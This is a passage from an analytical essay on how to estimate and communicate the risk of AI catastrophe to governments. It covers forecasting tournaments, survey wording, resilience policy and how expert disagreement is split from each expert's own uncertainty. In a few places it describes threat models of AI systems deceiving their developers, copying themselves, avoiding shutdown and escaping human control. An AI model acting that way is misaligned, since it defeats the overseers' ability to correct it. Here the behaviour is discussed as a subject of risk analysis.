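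Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and among those who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

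If critics are right that these probabilities are only guesses, a band is hardly better than a single figure. Even a range that spans a factor of ten is too precise if nobody can justify the order of magnitude. A consensus band makes several guesses look official. The widest band makes the lowest and highest guesses look like limits on the risk, and separate bands for each profession give its members' guesses the profession's prestige.

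Their position is less absolute than their title suggests. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence so that policymakers can judge whether the explanation is good enough, and they praise the tournament's report for doing this. They think governments should ignore surveys that only ask many researchers for a number and publish the average. Their best evidence is the hundredfold disagreement, and they know about it only because the tournament's organisers published the estimates. A minister who received no numbers wouldn't know how much the experts disagree.

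A reader commenting on the essay raises a different problem. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. With AI, it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them.

### Outcomes that nobody has imagined

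In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give a more theoretical reason for doubt. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think the uncertainty about AI is worse, because nobody can complete the list. They call this radical uncertainty, borrowing the term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a new drug causes it. But an AI system might cause kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, and an analyst can't assign a probability to an outcome they can't describe.

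Scenarios that nobody has imagined are a serious problem for an assessor who adds up the risks of separate scenarios, because the total leaves them out. They are a less serious problem for a forecaster who estimates the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, because that event is clearly defined even if nobody can list all the ways it might happen. The forecaster can raise the estimate to allow for unimagined scenarios, although the size of the increase is a guess.

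Carpenter and colleagues expect that firms or regulators will have to quantify the risk anyway, and they propose a better way to do it rather than concluding that governments should do without numbers. They model their proposal on a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. One of its scenarios is a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest.

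For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in twenty New York subway cars, where 5,000 people are then exposed as they ride. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine their estimates with those for past disasters, publish the results, and commission the next scenario.

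The calculation multiplies how often a disaster is likely to happen by its average damage. Suppose the underwriters expect an attack once in 200 years and put the damage at $100 billion, an average of $500 million a year. If an analyst working without the exercise had only a 25% chance of thinking of this attack, their estimate would on average be $375 million a year too low. Each new scenario leaves less of the risk unconsidered, but nobody can tell how much remains.

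Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can read a frightening story sceptically and give it a probability near zero. They acknowledge that nobody can check the estimated damage against a real event, that the writers may favour dramatic or familiar disasters, and that terrorists or a misaligned AI could learn from published scenarios. The terrorism scenarios are mostly local disasters, and insurers have long experience with property damage and medical bills. No underwriter has priced the death of 800 million people, so the method will probably work better for an attack on a subway than for a catastrophe on that scale.

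### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to make decisions, and those decisions can imply a probability. The precaution in the earlier examples is worth buying only if the risk exceeds 8%, so a regulator who turns it down is acting as if the risk were 8% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government can reject a restriction because nobody has justified it, just as a jury can acquit someone without believing they are innocent. This is a fair answer, but the regulator should still want to know how high the risk would have to be for the rejection to be a mistake. Judging whether the risk exceeds 8% is also easier than saying exactly what it is.

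Their own advice also depends on a judgement about probability, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The first commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident of this if the evidence is too poor for forecasts. They might answer that it is easier to tell whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to say how large the risk is. That is often true, but a government would still need reasons to believe that restrictions raise the risk, just as it would need reasons to believe a probability estimate.

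Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities let the public see who consistently predicts AI progress well, and that they work alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a track record. The dispute is mainly about forecasts of extinction and other catastrophes.

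If an assessor leaves out the numbers, officials will still ask how large the risk is, and the assessor will have to answer in words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15% chance of doom as evidence that she was a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. They would reserve the label for a risk about a thousand times smaller, roughly 1 in 7,000. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed the difference. Four of the five forecasters on the panel might call the risk "low", although their estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 3 in 100, a factor of 300,000. The word would hide far more disagreement than a band that spans a factor of ten.

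Sometimes a government only needs to compare options, and it can do that without knowing how large the risk is. If the whole panel agrees that one safeguard would remove half the risk and another, at the same price, would remove a tenth, the first is the better buy whichever expert's estimate is right. The two groups in the 2022 tournament likewise agreed that AI should get the largest share of extra money.

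Such rankings depend on agreement about how the harm would happen. Someone who mainly fears terrorists will want better checks on who can order synthetic DNA, while someone who fears that AI will escape human control will rank research on controlling AI first. A ranking also can't show whether even the best safeguard is worth adopting.

### Policies that work at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This resembles robust decision making, but without the simulations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their two goals are to reduce uncertainty about AI and to make society more resilient, or better able to withstand harm and adapt to it.

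Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They treat alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, as one defence among many. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and think it should become central. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, which could give early warning that AI is becoming able to improve itself.

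The idea has support beyond the sceptics. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* also calls alignment only one part of the puzzle. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI-related harm and how well it could cope and adapt. A government could use these to find, say, hospitals that can't function during a cyberattack, without estimating how likely an attack is.

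Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of ordinary measures against AI risks in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Governments could use AI to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They could also make biological attacks harder by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan call measures "extraordinary" if they restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They doubt that keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands would work for long, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

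The lowest and highest estimates on the five-forecaster panel give a rough test of which policies are sound across the whole range.

| Policy | If the risk is 1 in 10 million | If the risk is 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | Worth it, because it stops ordinary attacks | Worth it, but most of the risk may remain |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Worth it if the checks are cheap | Worth it, but only against biological attacks |
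| Testing new AI models before release | Worth it if delays are short | Worth it even with long delays |
| A long ban on more capable AI | Very costly, for almost no benefit | Possibly worth it, if governments can enforce it |

A policy can be worthwhile whatever the risk, yet not be enough if the risk is high. Suppose a resilience programme pays for itself by preventing ordinary crime and also reduces the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. Everyone on the panel should support it. But on the developer's estimate, the risk would fall only from 20% to 18%, and someone who believed that estimate would want much stronger measures as well. Kapoor and Narayanan can argue that such measures wouldn't work, but a government would have to weigh that argument separately, because distrust of probabilities doesn't show whether they would.

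How much to spend on a resilience programme also depends on the risk. The first million dollars spent on a hospital's computer security may pay for itself by preventing thefts and shutdowns, but the hundredth million may be worth spending only if a much larger disaster is fairly likely.

Resilience also takes time and cooperation between many institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build it. In *Load-Bearing* (3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures. Those policymakers would then have to decide how large a risk justifies such measures.

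## Whether the experts are answering the same question

Officials deciding how large a risk would justify extraordinary measures have to compare estimates from people who often answered different questions. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the questions, and an assessor can remove that part by wording them more carefully. The rest is disagreement about what AI will do, which would remain however the questions were worded.

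### Percentages and odds

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts on both questions. The institute then asked the same people to answer in the form "1 in X", and gave them examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, the latter 600,000 times lower than the first median for AI.

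The organisers had changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Percentages may anchor people too, because the ones they see in daily life are mostly between 1% and 100%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from September 2024. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left. They probably meant "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is much evidence of what they believe.

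Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger's answer was about 1 in 50,000. One improved guess is weak evidence that examples help, but researchers can repeat the test with many rare events of known frequency, and Karger's colleagues had begun to do so.

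By the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably smaller, since many AI experts already have a figure in mind and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their answers 600-fold, which is more than the largest gap between the two groups' medians in the tournament. Both groups answered in the same format, though, so unless one group is more easily swayed, a new format would move both medians and leave their ratio about the same. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on which band the experts belong in than on whether they disagree.

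Likelihood levels like those of Wisakanto and colleagues come with everyday comparisons, such as the chance of a royal flush. An expert who sees these comparisons might give a much lower estimate than the same expert would give if asked for a percentage.

Experts' answers also depend on how a question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the organisers asked about all "occupations" or all "tasks". One of the panel report's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two mean the same thing. Even so, few readers of a headline about "human-level AI" would expect the wording to change the date that much.

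### Different events and different dates

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters about "existential catastrophe", which they defined as extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Definitions differ between studies, so a disaster that counts in one may not count in another.

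| What happens | Tournament: catastrophe | Tournament: extinction | Rosenberg and colleagues: existential catastrophe | AI researchers' survey: extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dies within a year, and the population later recovers | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Within a year only 500,000 people are left, and their numbers never recover | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
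| The population halves gradually over fifty years | No | No | No | Only if the damage is permanent |
| Nobody dies, but AI systems take control for good | No | No | No | Yes |

A disaster that killed a million people would meet the threshold in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study but would count in none of these columns. Two experts could therefore agree on the chance of the outcome in every row and still publish very different numbers. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the Rosenberg project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes from AI, and so found the focus on extinction confusing.

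In the tournament, how the outcome was defined could affect the forecast more than which group made it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, for all causes combined, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, a ninefold difference. Superforecasters and experts differed at most sixfold on either outcome.

Comparing answers to different questions can exaggerate or hide disagreement. The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%. Quoting these as the two groups' views of "AI risk" implies a 120,000-fold disagreement, although their medians never differed by more than a factor of 200 on the same question. Comparing the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100 would instead suggest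 that the groups nearly agreed.

Estimates are also hard to compare when the question gives no deadline. Suppose two people both say 10%, but one is thinking of the next ten years and the other of the next 75. If each spreads the risk evenly over the period, the first expects about 1% a year and the second about 0.14%, a sevenfold difference.

### A share of the panel reported as a probability

A published result can misstate the question even when every expert answered the same one. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 23% for "rapid" progress was a predicted share of votes, but the first report presented it as a probability. Bouchard objected in November 2025, titotal took up the criticism, and the institute had corrected the wording by 2 December.

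titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks about 86% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, that 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The organisers scored answers by squared error, which rewards people for predicting the average outcome. The expert's best answer is then 23% of 86 plus 77% of 20, or about 35%. If the organisers had scored by absolute error, which rewards people for predicting the middle outcome, the best answer would have been 20%.

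Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions, and correcting the report can't separate them.

The institute asked so indirectly because it wanted to be able to score the forecasts. In 2030, people may still argue about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal would ask for the plain probability first and then add a question about the panel for scoring, much as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did with reciprocal scoring. The mistake affected only one of the 18 questions, and that one wasn't about catastrophe. But it was one of the few about AI progress in general, and other people were likely to quote the result.

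### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were 11 domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. All 22 estimated the chance of the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

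The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion may not have caused even these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Members of each camp could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

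The researchers used "cruxes" to mean questions that might change people's estimates by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned camp would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet both camps expected this crux to close only about one percentage point of the gap between their estimates. AI's near-term economic effects, which people argue about far more often, were weaker cruxes.

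The camps agreed on more than their risk estimates suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned camp 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. That helps to explain why they were so much closer on the risk of severe harm over a thousand years, though the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being.

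The dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp reasoned that many less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, died out after humans arrived. The concerned camp was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Rewording the question would not reconcile these views. The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is. The study is also more than three years old, and AI has changed enough since then that either camp may now hold different views.

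### Whether respondents know the arguments

Most people who answer surveys about AI risk don't spend weeks studying the other side's case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which is another small example of a result changing its meaning on the way to the summary.)

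Field found two clusters of beliefs among respondents, with some seeing AI as a tool that people control and others as an agent that people might fail to control. When asked about an AI catastrophe, someone who sees AI as a tool may picture criminals or reckless companies, while someone who sees it as an agent may picture a system pursuing its own aims. They could then be estimating different risks even when given the same definition.

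Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Field then had the participants read a short text, which for most was a warning about AI or other dangerous technology, and their views hardly changed.

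The sample is too weak for firm conclusions. Only about one person in ten replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Field also asked people how strongly they agreed with statements rather than asking for probabilities, so the survey can't show whether learning the arguments would move a sceptic from 0.1% to 10% or only to 0.2%. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less about technical machine learning than their colleagues.

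### How small differences multiply

Most of titotal's eight reasons why estimates vary so much concern habits of judgement. One is misplaced humility. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5%, because anything lower sounds overconfident, although the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Another is groupthink, where people copy a respected thinker's figure until it looks like a consensus. But one of the most important reasons is that differences multiply across the steps of an estimate, which may also explain why people disagree so much about 2030.

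Suppose two experts split the path to an AI catastrophe into five steps and estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Worried expert | Doubtful expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than humans exists by 2100 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| It has goals that conflict with human survival | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Its developers fail to notice or correct this | 60% | 20% | 3 |
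| It obtains the means to kill on a huge scale | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Nobody stops it before a tenth of humanity dies | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| All five | 11.7% | 0.14% | 81 |

Neither expert gave an extreme answer to any question, yet their results are nearly two orders of magnitude apart, in LL-8 and LL-6. If the differences were random errors, some would cancel out. Four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, would give a product typically wrong by a factor of nine. But tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is therefore probably pessimistic about the others too, so the differences multiply.

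The table also helps to explain why resolving a single crux narrows the disagreement so little. If the doubtful expert accepts 60% for one of the disputed steps, their estimate triples to 0.43%, which closes a quarter of the gap between the two experts in orders of magnitude but only 2.5% of it in percentage points. If instead the worried expert accepts 20% for one step, their estimate falls to 3.9%, which also closes a quarter of the gap in orders of magnitude but two-thirds of it in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues measured their best crux in percentage points, a scale on which even a large proportional change in a sceptic's estimate looks small.

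Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can mislead if the forecaster forgets that each step depends on those before it. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, a 2% chance of doing so. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. titotal thinks his most likely mistake was to overlook that a candidate who survives the early stages has a better chance in the later ones. Similarly, an AI system that has already deceived its developers is probably better than most at outwitting everyone else. If the doubtful expert had missed this, and corrected for it by raising each of the last two steps from 20% to 40%, their overall estimate would quadruple to 0.58%. In that case, writing the condition into each step of the question would remove part of the gap.

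### What better questions could remove

Careful wording could remove much of the gap between figures from different studies, but probably little of the gap between people who have already answered the same question. Figures from different studies can differ many thousandfold, as the mismatched tournament medians do, and an assessor can prevent this by fixing the event, the deadline and the answer format before anyone gives a number. To check whether the format changes the answers, the assessor could ask each panel member twice, once for a percentage and once for odds with examples. If one person's two answers fall in different bands, the report should print both, because otherwise the band would depend on which format the assessor chose.

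Asking about each step, or about stated scenarios as in the panel's ninth wave, mainly shows where people disagree. In the tournament, the AI experts and superforecasters disagreed about the world itself, and more about how quickly capable AI would change it than about what AI would be able to do. Karger says the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the AI experts by 2046, a modest difference. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%.

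Better questions could also help people find out sooner who is right. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, for *Conditional Trees* and turned their answers into 75 questions about warning signs. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers to some of these would change their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. The questions due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, but it was only about 6% as informative to them as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

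## Telling an expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts

Even when experts answer the same question, they will differ from one another, and each may also be unsure of their own answer. Either can produce a wide band. Suppose an assessor asks two panels for the chance of an AI catastrophe and lets every member give a range. On panel A, every range centres on 1 in 1,000 but is very wide, because nobody is at all sure. On panel B, half the members centre on 1 in 10,000 and half on 1 in 100, and each is sure of their figure to within a factor of two or three. The assessor could honestly publish the same band for both panels, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

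An exact comparison of the panels is easier in powers of ten, where 1 in 100 becomes −2, 1 in 1,000 becomes −3 and 1 in 10,000 becomes −4. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average, and the variance is its square.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of the experts' ranges | All at −3 | Half at −4, half at −2 |
| Each expert's own standard deviation | 1.02 | 0.2 |
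| Variance from own uncertainty | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance from disagreement | 0 | 1 |
| Total variance | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Share from disagreement | 0% | 96% |

The published band covers one standard deviation on either side of the average, so it is the same for both panels. But a reader should respond to the two panels differently. The members of panel A lack evidence, and they can't get it by debating each other. A government that trusts them should pay for tests and experiments, and meanwhile prefer measures it can easily reverse.

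The most useful question about panel B is why its two halves differ. They may have had different events in mind, which a short exchange of emails could clear up. If they answered the same question from the same evidence, at least one half is far too confident. A regulator who plans for 1 in 1,000, the middle of the band, will be using a figure that every member of panel B rejects. Panel B's band also depends much more on who was invited. If half the members had not taken part, panel B's band could have shrunk to a narrow range around either figure, while panel A's would be the same.

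### Splitting the variance

The shares in the table come from the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. Pick one expert at random, then pick one value at random from that expert's range, giving more weight to the values the expert thinks more likely. Over many repetitions, the values form what statisticians call a mixture distribution, and its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' averages

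The average of the experts' own variances measures own uncertainty, and the variance of their averages measures disagreement.

Murphy and colleagues apply this law to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. When a question asks for a quantity, each expert gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The researchers fit a smooth curve to those three numbers, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with only one limit, such as sums of money. They then combine the curves into a mixture, weighting the experts to correct for who took part, and split its variance. Across all such questions in the first three waves, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between them made up 51%.

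In forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 47%. The middle half of the mixture ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. The raw answers, without any fitted curves, also show that the two sources of spread were similar in size. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, and the typical 25th and 75th percentiles within an expert's own forecast were 9% and 28%. A reader shown only one of these ranges could hardly tell whether it described disagreement between experts or a single expert's uncertainty.

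The shares don't show how large each part is. For the same question, the mixture's standard deviation grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while own uncertainty's share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. In percentage points, own uncertainty rose from about 4.6 to 16 and disagreement from about 3.4 to 15. So experts were less sure of their forecasts for 2030 than for 2025, even though their own uncertainty made up a smaller share of the variance. For sales of drugs discovered with AI, disagreement's share fell instead, from 59% of the variance for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

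Murphy and colleagues caution that their results may be less reliable in the tails, meaning the very low and very high values. The experts gave no information about how their beliefs were spread below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the fitted curve fills in that half of each expert's distribution. Two symmetrical curves can have the same 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles while one has nearly twice the variance of the other, because it allows for more extreme values. If every expert's true beliefs followed the higher-variance curve, the experts' own uncertainty would make up about 65% of the variance instead of 49%. This is a serious limitation because the tails matter most for a catastrophe.

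The researchers also note that a mixture isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. It describes the range of opinion, though incompletely. Suppose the members of panel B debate until each thinks the two halves of the panel are equally likely to be right. Each member then puts half their belief on figures around 1 in 10,000 and half on figures around 1 in 100. The mixture is unchanged, but disagreement has fallen from 96% of the variance to zero. An assessor who published only the mixture would hide the panel's agreement.

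Some experts are divided in this way. One member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described being torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and thinking that people are wrong to see intelligence as unique to humans. A smooth curve through three percentiles might well miss the two separate possibilities such a person has in mind.

### Why the split fails for a one-off event

An expert can spread their belief about the share of work hours over many values, such as 5%, 18% or 60%, but a catastrophe either happens by the deadline or doesn't. Murphy and colleagues ask for a single probability on yes-or-no questions, so their 49% and 51% don't apply to those questions or to estimates of catastrophe.

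The law still holds if the assessor counts a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. With p for each expert's probability and p̄ for the average of all of them, it becomes:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(1 − p) + variance of p

For the five-forecaster panel, the mean estimate p̄ is about 4.7%. The total variance is 0.0446, of which 0.0386 counts as the forecasters' own uncertainty and 0.0060 as disagreement between them. Disagreement makes up only about 13% of the variance, although the highest estimate is two million times the lowest.

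The formula's term for an expert's own uncertainty, p(1 − p), measures doubt about the outcome but not doubt about the probability itself. Someone who knows that a die is fair is sure that the chance of a six is 1 in 6, but still can't tell what the next roll will be. The term is the same for an expert who has studied AI for twenty years and firmly believes the risk is 3% as for one who picked 3% because it sounded reasonable. We can't tell these two cases apart if each expert gives only one probability.

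The formula also makes disagreement over small probabilities almost invisible. Disagreement's share of the variance can't exceed the panel's highest estimate. If that estimate is 1%, disagreement makes up at most 1% of the variance, even if another expert says 1 in a trillion. Removing the developer from the five-forecaster panel would reduce disagreement's share from 13% to less than 2%, although the highest remaining estimate would still be 300,000 times the lowest. Publishing that figure would give the impression that the experts practically agreed.

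### Asking for a range around the probability

The obvious remedy is to ask each expert for a range as well as a probability, as the assessor did with panels A and B. The second domain expert might answer 3 in 100, with a range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues did this in climate science. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, they asked 43 scientists for ranges around the probabilities of events such as a major change in the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest. The answers showed large uncertainty, but the researchers could still calculate a cautious lower limit for the probability that at least one of the events would occur.

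It is less clear what an expert's range around their own probability means. An expert can be unsure how often a bent coin lands heads, and many tosses would give the answer. An AI catastrophe this century has no such frequency, so some people conclude that the expert's probability already expresses all their doubt and that a range around it makes no sense. An expert who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 5% should bet as if it were 3%, just like someone who is sure of 3%.

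There are at least two sensible ways to read the range an expert gives for a probability. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, treats it as an approximate probability, meaning that the expert's figure would probably lie within the range if they took more time to work it out. Read this way, the range measures how carefully the expert has thought about the question, but not how much the evidence could still change.

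An assessor can also ask where the expert's estimate might be after another year of research. Two experts may both say 3%, while one expects to stay there and the other expects to move to either 1% or 10%. This difference doesn't affect how either should bet today, but it matters to a government deciding whether to pay for the research or wait for the results. This seems the better question for a risk assessment, because anyone can check a year later whether the estimates moved as much as the experts expected.

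It also provides a consistency test. The average of an expert's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present estimate. The expert who expects to reach either 1% or 10% must therefore see about a 22% chance of reaching 10%. An expert who gives a very small probability can have hardly any doubt about the reasoning behind it. The first generalist on the five-forecaster panel, for example, might fail the test. Suppose they admit a 1% chance that further study would persuade them that the developer's 1 in 5 is correct. That possibility alone adds 1% of 20%, or 0.2%, to the average, which is 20,000 times their stated 1 in 10 million. They must either raise their estimate or claim to be much surer than 99% that further study won't persuade them.

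The same arithmetic applies to panel A. Its members' ranges centre on 1 in 1,000, but a member asked for a single probability should give a little over 1%, because the high values in so wide a range raise the average far more than the low values reduce it. If an assessor asks for a "best estimate", one expert may give the centre and another the average, so their answers may differ tenfold even when their beliefs are identical. The question has to specify whether experts should give the centre or the average.

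### Experts who may not have a single probability

The discussion so far has assumed that every expert has one definite probability, however unsure they are about it. Millner, Calel and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* (2013), using a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds five red and five blue balls, and another holds ten balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, which implies a probability of one half for red in both. Yet they would rather bet on red in the urn with the known mix. No single probability for each urn can explain both choices.

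The researchers gave 29 climate scientists a similar choice about climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Each scientist first gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for it. Someone whose 50th percentile was 3°C could then bet $50 on sensitivity being above 3°C, or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls. A scientist who really gave both events a probability of one half should have been indifferent between the two bets. The researchers offered comparable bets at the other two percentiles.

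Five of the 29 scientists (17%) made at least one choice about the climate that no single probability could explain, and nine (31%) did so with Ellsberg's urns. Three of those nine also did so about the climate, compared with two of the other 20. We would expect this pattern if some scientists disliked betting on unknown odds and felt that the odds for the climate were partly unknown. But the result depends on very few people, and chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about 8% of the time. The link was clearer for bets on very high climate sensitivity, where the scientists had less evidence.

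Inconsistent choices were no more common among scientists who had given wide ranges. With only five such scientists, the test could easily have missed a connection, but Millner and colleagues have a good reason to treat inconsistent choices and wide ranges separately. Someone can be content to bet on a wide range, or can give a narrow one while suspecting that the whole approach behind it is wrong. Asking for a range captures the uncertainty expressed by its width but may miss that suspicion.

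Millner and colleagues therefore advise testing whether experts have single probabilities before asking them for ranges, and they find the climate study by Kriegler and colleagues hard to interpret because it skipped this step. An expert who has a single probability may invent a range just to fill in the form. Still, 24 of the 29 scientists passed the test, so asking for one probability seems reasonable for most experts on a well-studied quantity. Millner and colleagues expected more failures on less familiar questions, and AI catastrophe is surely one of those.

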